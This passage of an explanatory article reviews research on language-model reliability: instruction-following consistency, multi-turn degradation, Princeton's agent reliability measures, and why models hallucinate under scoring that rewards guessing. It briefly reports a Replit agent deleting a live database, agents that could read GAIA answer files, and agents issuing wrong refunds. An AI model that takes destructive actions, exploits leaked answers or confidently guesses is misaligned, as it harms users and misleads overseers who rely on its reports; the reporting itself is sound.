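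Passing ten prompts is also harder than passing one, even if every prompt is equally difficult. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independent of the others, it would pass all ten 65.8% of the time. It actually passed all ten 78.4% of the time, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in certain sets.

Each of the table's three middle columns gives the share of sets in which a model passed the original and three cousins of one kind. These columns are equally strict, so they allow a fairer comparison.

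| Model | Original only | With 3 rewordings | With 3 added rules | With 3 changed requirements or tasks | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Rewording alone lowers GPT-5's score by 5.5 points, compared with 9.4 for added rules and 7.2 for changed requirements or tasks. More than half of the loss therefore appears even when the task stays the same, and this is also true of GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen model. Llama, the best of the open models, loses only 3.2 points to rewording but about 12 to each of the other changes, so most of its drop probably comes from requests that are harder or contain more rules. Chance alone doesn't explain the drop, since Llama passed all ten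 identical repeats of a prompt (the pass^k measure) 85.6% of the time.

So the inconsistency is real, but the headline drops overstate it. They may still be a fair guide to what users experience, since someone who got a good 400-word post last week and wants about 450 words this week would not think of the second request as harder.

### Three remedies

Dong and colleagues first tried to predict which prompts a model would fail, so that an app could reword them in advance. They scored each method by how often it ranked a prompt the model followed above one it did not, where guessing gives 0.5. Asking two Qwen models how confident they were gave 0.549 and 0.518, barely better than guessing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity before they replied reached about 0.76. This is useful but still far too unreliable for deciding which requests to trust.

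Next, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,600 other cousin prompts, with replies from Llama that had passed the checks. Its reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to over 45%, while training on general instructions lowered it slightly. But the training prompts came from the same 541 originals as the test, and the researchers removed only exact matches, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of request.

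The third remedy was to use more computing power on each reply. Longer reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B worse. Generating several replies and having a program pick one that obeyed the rules worked best. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B, a far larger model. The gains levelled off at around twelve attempts.

This method requires a program that can check whether a reply is good. An app could easily use one to keep a text message under a length limit, but a word counter can't check whether a summary of a landlord's letter is accurate.

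### Requests that arrive piece by piece

IFEval++ gives the model each request in a single message, but people often begin with a vague request and add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user. The model under test could attempt an answer at every turn, and one correct attempt counted as success.

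Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the models received it all at once. Splitting an instruction also changed its wording, so Laban and colleagues tried putting all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Scores then averaged 95.1% of their level with the original instruction, which means that the wording was a minor cause and most of the loss came from spreading the request over a conversation.

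One of the six tasks, writing tool calls, closely resembles what an assistant does when it sets a reminder or sends a message. On this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8% with the full instruction, 98.1% with the bulleted list and 36.3% when the same information arrived in pieces.

The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. They defined a model's aptitude as its score in a good run (the 90th percentile) and its unreliability as the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 10th percentile). In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Lowering the temperature to 0 did little to help in these conversations. GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 2.8 with full instructions.

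Models tended to answer before they had all the details, guess the missing ones, and keep relying on those guesses after the real details arrived. Similarly, in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, earlier mistakes led to further ones.

Repeating the information helped only partly. GPT-4o averaged 59.1% on four of the tasks in split conversations, and 65.3% when each message repeated everything the user had said so far. A single recap at the end raised the average to 76.6%, but giving the same list of details at the start of a fresh conversation raised it to 90.9%. Someone whose conversation has gone wrong will therefore probably do better to open a new one and put the whole request in the first message.

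The simulated users were unusually methodical, revealing at most one detail per message. But in a smaller test with two models, the problem appeared even when Laban and colleagues split an instruction into only two pieces. They think real conversations probably go worse, because real users can wander off the subject or never supply a necessary detail.

A newer paper, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), confirms the effect. All five models it tested did worse when instructions arrived in pieces, with relatively large losses on tool calls and database queries. The models that scored best on complete instructions did not always lose the least. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every method of retrieving documents for the model improved its answers but still left a gap in performance between complete and split requests.

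Training looks more promising. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes teaching models to behave in a conversation as they already do when they receive the full request, and concludes that this can largely close the gap. The experiments used five models, including small ones such as Llama-3.1-8B, with about 100 test instructions per task.

### What a high IFBench score means

IFEval has been public since 2023, so a model may do well on its 25 kinds of constraint partly because developers trained the model on similar ones. In 2025, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues created IFBench, which has 58 new kinds of constraint. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page lists 294 prompts, and a model must satisfy every constraint in a prompt to pass it.

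The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark itself. Its *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The benchmark has 294 prompts, so the gap is about one prompt and the order of the top three means little.

A model that scores 83% can usually obey an explicit and fairly unusual rule when it gets the whole request at once, but it breaks at least one rule in about one prompt in six. Everyday rules are often easier, as GPT-5's results on word counts suggest, so the score is better for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular user's requests will fail.

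Results also depend heavily on which instructions testers choose. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) gave 20 prompts to 256 models. The models passed 66.9% of the tests of simple constraints but only 12.0% of those that involved manipulating letters, such as reversing them. A ten-second time limit may have lowered the scores of slower models.

Some ordinary requests are difficult for a model because they conflict with its training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests, including advice without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scored 72.7% on the English questions about unusual formatting. Another language model marked the replies, and it agreed with human experts 98% of the time. Some of the test's other instructions, such as giving deliberately wrong answers, are less likely to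 come up in everyday use.

A high IFBench score also does not guarantee that a reply is true, because a summary can follow every rule about length and keywords and still contain an invented fact.

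## The Princeton study: the same task run many times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied whether an agent that changed a flight booking correctly today would do so again tomorrow, which IFEval++ cannot show because it involves no tools. They gave agents the same tasks several times, then repeated the tasks with reworded requests and tools that failed. They presented the final version of their paper in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

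### Four parts of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition does not yet suit agents. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will deal with, and it is often unclear what counts as a failure. They therefore looked at what engineers check in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and found four recurring concerns:

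- Consistency means that the agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again.
- Robustness means that it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrives in another format.
- Predictability means that its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded.
- Safety means that it rarely breaks rules and does little harm when it does.

The group split these into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters, such as when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database.

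### The tasks and the test conditions

The researchers used two existing tests. GAIA consists of questions that most people can answer but that take several steps, such as finding a web page, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings, and changes them or issues refunds. The agent passes if the airline's database is correct at the end. τ-bench is closer to what people want from an everyday assistant, because the agent acts on someone's behalf and has to follow rules.

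The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness but not the rounding effects that Thinking Machines measured. They also ran the tasks with three kinds of disturbance:

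- GPT-4o reworded each request five times in the style of people typing in a hurry. One result was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".
- One tool call in five met a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Data arrived in a different format, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

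### What an average hides

Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs. Its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and its overall outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. If p is 1, the result is 1. If p is 0.9, then 2p − 1 is 0.8 and the result is 0.64. If p is 0.5, and the agent might as well toss a coin, the result is 0.

If p is 0, (2p − 1)² is 1, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. This is because the formula measures only whether the runs agree. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that did not simply repeat accuracy, but the score means little without the accuracy next to it. Princeton University's results page *Claude 3 Haiku* shows that the model succeeded in only 20.5% of its τ-bench runs but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. The university's *GPT-5.2* page gives a score of 0.80 for a model that succeeded about three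 times as often.

Pass^k requires every attempt to succeed, so it does not reward failure. The table compares two imaginary agents with the same average success rate. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, and each attempt is independent. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
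| Succeeds at least once in 8 attempts (pass@8) | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Succeeds in all 8 attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Agent A's 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. If someone gives each agent the same ten chores every day for eight days, Agent A will probably get five or six of them wrong at least once, and nobody can predict which. Agent B will get only one wrong, the same one every day.

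With only five runs per task, agents look somewhat steadier than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would score about 0.2 for outcome consistency instead of 0, because its five runs would sometimes have the same result by chance. An early version of the formula was too harsh, giving 0 to any task whose runs did not all agree. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the group corrected it in the final version. In *New Paper*, an article about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but the correction has made that range obsolete.

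### What the repeated runs showed

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results for all 15 models, averaged over the two tests. The table shows six of the models in order of release. "Rewording" is accuracy on the reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. The last column shows how well a model's confidence separated its successes from its failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

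| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Rewording | Calibration | Telling successes from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
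| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Over about two years, accuracy rose far more than overall reliability, which did not exceed 0.87 for any model. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's page for GPT-5.5, *Agent*, lists its reliability as 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. The group suggests that the results differ because τ-bench's airline desk, with its fixed set of tools, leaves fewer ways to go wrong than the open web used in GAIA.

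The gains in reliability look small partly because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.69, which left less room for improvement than there was in accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash closed about half of the gap between that score and perfect reliability, and about three quarters of the equivalent gap in accuracy. Reliability did lag behind accuracy, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 models. An agent would score 0.87 if four tasks in five came out the same way in all five runs and each of the rest came out one way in four runs and the other way in one. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to check even when the result is right.

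Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.73 and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and therefore vary more. The formula may also explain part of the difference, because Flash is less accurate and every task it always fails raises its consistency score. But the formula can't explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash was more consistent than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since Flash was also slightly more accurate in that case.

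Agents failed more often when requests were reworded than when their tools broke. When the requests looked hastily typed, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about a quarter of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost about a twentieth. The losses were larger on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question may start with the wrong web search and base every later step on the results.

Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed, but the simulated faults were mild. In the group's outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would therefore reach the agent, affecting about 2% of all tool calls. The near-perfect scores show that agents can cope with an occasional error message, but don't show whether they can work through a long outage.

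Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, but an agent can be well calibrated and still give no useful warnings. If it succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate of the 15 models, scored 0.54 for distinguishing its successes from its failures, barely better than guessing. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by leaving out the tasks on which they reported the least confidence. A user who checks only the low-confidence results will therefore miss many of the mistakes.

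Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means medium and 1 means high. Multiplying the two gives 0.03, and subtracting that from 1 gives its safety score of 0.97. The score was high because violations were rare, even though their average severity was above medium.

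Princeton University's tracker has no results for models released after May 2026, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests these newer models on 122 long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These ordinary pass rates don't measure how consistently a model passes the same task. A model that passes 43% of tasks might pass the same ones every time, or it might have a 43% chance on each task, in which case it would pass all of eight attempts on only about one task in a thousand.

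### Weights, tests, software and grading

An outside review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, objects that the overall score weights its parts equally, although different users need different things. This matters because outcome consistency, which is probably what most people mean by reliability, makes up only a ninth of the total. If a model went from the lowest outcome consistency in the study to the highest, its overall score would rise by less than 0.04. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have almost the same overall score, but Gemini is the better choice for someone who wants the same result every time, and GPT-5.5 for someone who wants a warning about likely mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at the separate measures.

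PREreview also questions the use of self-reported confidence, since the wording of the question can change how confident a model says it is. The group argues that users of commercial models usually have no other way to get an estimate. The review's concern about using an AI model to judge harm is harder to answer, and the group concedes that GPT-4o's judgments can themselves be unreliable.

The tests cover a narrow range of work. τ-bench contributes 26 tasks, all about one airline, and neither test involves sorting a real inbox or running a household for a month. The group expects that other tasks could produce different results. The evidence that reliability lags is therefore stronger for these two kinds of work than for assistants in general.

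The software around a model can also change the results a great deal. *HAL*, a leaderboard from the same Princeton group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on another test, CORE-Bench, with the agent software Claude Code than with the researchers' own software, especially after they fixed some grading errors. They declared the test solved. The reliability study used only one software setup for each test. A different setup, with better rules for retrying or asking the user, might make the same model more dependable.

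Grading errors can make an agent look worse than it is. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original τ-bench airline test. Princeton University's *Benchmark* mentions answer keys that required agents to cancel flights against the airline's own policy, and tasks that were impossible because their dates had passed. Princeton University's *Provider*, which compares Google's models, shows that removing the faulty tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% to 71.8% and its predictability from 0.56 to 0.78. An agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not improve as dependably across models, so bad grading explains only part of the unreliability.

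GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could sometimes look up the answers. A file containing them sat in a folder the agent could open, and copies were online. The group blocked these routes before the final runs. It also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. Those repeated failures would have counted as perfect consistency.

A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable as their accuracy rises, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only near 100% accuracy, and that current agents are not close to that on realistic tasks. They acknowledge that even the slower progress in the preprint's results would lead to perfect reliability in about three years if it continued in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going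 from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Vague requests and different choices

Some variation between runs comes from the request. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. One agent, built on GPT-5, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

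The researchers suspected that unclear instructions were partly to blame. They had GPT-5 rewrite each instruction to spell out what the marking program would check, without giving away the solution. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions but let the agent try again up to five times after a failure. Some agents were told only that they had failed, while others got feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. The table gives pass^3 for three models.

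| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries without feedback | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt at a clear instruction than with several attempts at the original instruction. The unclear instructions were ordinary. When asked to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 set it for the open document, but the simulated user wanted it for all future documents. Kimi was asked to add a "note" to a slide and added a comment, but the user meant speaker notes. Both readings of each request are reasonable, and an agent that picks one at random will look unreliable even if it carries out its choice perfectly.

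The gains probably overstate what clearer wording would do for a real user. GPT-5 could read the marking program, so some rewritten instructions matched the test's mistakes instead of the user's wishes. In one task, the user asked for five addresses, but the marking program wrongly accepted only three, so the "clarified" instruction asked for three. Feedback after a failed attempt also comes too late if the agent has already sent an email to the wrong person. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that agents should resolve ambiguity with the user while they work, though they did not test an agent that asks before it acts.

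Removing randomness was a less dependable remedy. When the researchers set the temperature to 0 and eliminated the effect of batch size, two small models became more reliable, but a third fell from 22.2% to 16.6% on pass^3. Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the researchers changed irrelevant details such as the wallpaper, cursor size and time zone. An agent could therefore succeed every time on an unchanged computer and still fail after its owner moves the dock.

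Some differences between runs are harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 office tasks ten times each, using simulated tools for email, calendars and contacts. The models were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order (average similarity 0.87, where 1 means identical). They were less consistent in the details they filled in, such as search words or the text of a message (0.69).

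When a model's sequence of tools was stable from run to run, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Variation in the details had no significant relationship with correctness. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" made both the tools and the details less consistent. When runs differed, the first difference appeared within the first two steps 60% of the time, so Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first tool calls with those of an earlier run and flagging any that differ.

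However, the link between unstable tool use and failure comes partly from how the study marked the runs. A run counted as wrong if it skipped a required tool, and skipping a tool in only some runs also makes the sequence less stable. Differences in the details passed to a tool can matter too. Searching for "Alice" or "alice" makes no difference, but a calendar entry on the wrong day is a failure even if every run used the same tools. The study's advice to watch the early steps is reasonable, but a monitor that checked only the choice of tools would miss the wrong date. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

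### Helping a person or replacing one

How much unreliability people can accept depends on how the agent's output is used. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation. The researchers think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. Some variation can even help when a person makes the final choice, for example when a brainstorming tool offers different ideas each time.

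Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone where mistakes are serious would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They do not think agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. For example, an assistant that handles twenty chores a day would make two mistakes a day at 90% accuracy and one every fifty days at 99.9%.

The same everyday assistant often does both kinds of work. If it drafts a reply to a landlord with the wrong date, a user who reads the draft can fix the mistake in a few seconds, but if it sends the reply by itself, the landlord gets the wrong date. A single setting, such as whether the assistant may send mail without approval, can therefore change how reliable it needs to be. Approval is a safeguard only if the user reads the drafts, including the ones that sound confident.

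## OpenAI's explanation of why models hallucinate

A user who reads every draft can still miss an invented detail, because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

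Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They trace such errors to two stages of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, produces false statements even if all the training text is true. Later training should remove them, but developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. To turn this idea into a formula, Kalai and colleagues imagine a quiz. Half its items are valid statements from the training text, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take the quiz, because it assigns every statement a probability. If there are E plausible errors, a statement with a probability above 1/E counts as "valid" and anything else as "error". The model's performance on the quiz then sets a minimum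 for how often it writes something false:

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here m is the share of quiz items the model mislabels, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can mislabel an item. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/E. The error's share of the quiz is half of 1/E, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the quiz. If the model labels a valid statement as an error, it gives too little probability to something in the training text. A calibrated model must give the missing probability to other unlikely statements, and most of those are false.

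The bound can be close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model labels them all errors and gets the valid half of the quiz wrong, which makes m 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

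The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the number of plausible statements is finite. Errors in the text would probably lead the model to make more errors. The bound is useful only if there are far more wrong statements than valid ones and the model is well calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement, but it is poorly calibrated (its δ is large) because its output looks nothing like the training text.

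Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If a model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining pushes the model towards such improvements. They also reprint OpenAI data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred outputs. The bound therefore explains where errors come from but doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished assistant.

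### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a model can only know someone's birthday if it has read the date somewhere. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares this to sorting photos of pets by birthday rather than by whether they show cats or dogs, which no algorithm could learn to do, however many photos it had.

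Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has never read from the number it has read exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. If every species on the list has turned up dozens of times, the list is probably almost complete. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For facts without any pattern, the error rate after pretraining is, with at least 99% probability,

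error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, such as 364 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower that figure. For a well-calibrated model, the minimum is about 19% with a billion examples but less than 8% with a million.

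The model may remember perfectly well the birthdays it has read only once. Their number matters only because it indicates how many birthdays the model has never read. This fits with how models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong but invent dates for people who appear in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

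Some errors have causes other than rare facts. Books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Models can also make mistakes about the text of the question itself. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D.

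### Why guessing pays

A model could avoid many of these errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none, so guessing always gives the higher expected score.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included IFEval, the instruction-following test, and SWE-bench, where an agent gets zero whether it submits a faulty software repair or admits that it could not find one. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors gets 5 or 6.

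OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes ahead of GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right 46% of the time when it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

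*Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and also told both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini then scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without this instruction because it declined to guess, not because it knew less.

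These results show that guessing raises scores, but not how much those scores led developers to train models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on this test, so a developer can resist the incentive.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, answering is worth on average

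c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, which has no penalty for wrong answers, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

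| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of a guess at 60% confidence | Value of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The earlier break-even rate for delegation follows the same rule. A success saved the user 5 minutes and an error left them 55 minutes worse off, so the penalty is 11 times the reward and t is 11/12, or 91.7%.

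Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want testers to do the same in the main tests of AI models, instead of adding separate hallucination tests, and to tell the model the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily does best when the penalty is small and a more cautious one does best when it is large, so testers would have to agree on one penalty for every purpose. If the penalty is stated in the question, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers.

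For the *Nature* version, the researchers tried this on four models. They also tested a simple self-check, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives accuracy under ordinary grading and the average score when the question stated a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with self-check | Score with stated penalty | Score with stated penalty and self-check |
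|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The self-check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers penalized errors, the self-check improved every score, whether or not they told the models about the penalty. The experiment therefore supports penalizing errors more clearly than it supports announcing the penalty.

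Stating the penalty had some effect even without the self-check. GPT-5 scored 0.05 when a penalty of 1 was hidden and 0.18 when it was stated. But the models remained overconfident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the self-check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. An assistant has to work out for itself that a mistake about a medicine matters more than one about a film.

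Testers have adopted part of the proposal. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, cites the 2025 paper and uses almost the same score:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The AA-Omniscience index runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. The test's instructions, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but do not state the penalty. The test is also new, whereas Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to change the scoring of existing tests.

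### Whether errors are inevitable

OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that would never state a falsehood because it answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do, to argue that no model can be free of hallucination. In their first proof, they number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. More training does not help, because the list already includes every later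 version of every model.

Another proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a model gave wrong answers for only a finite number of programs, someone could add a table of corrections and get a program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

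These proofs do not contradict OpenAI's claim, because they do not allow for abstention. In the halting proof, the model has to answer yes or no. In the first proof, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it differs from the answer the proof defines as correct. Together, the proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model could still avoid false statements by declining to answer some questions. Mohsin and colleagues recognize this option but treat a refusal as another kind of failure.

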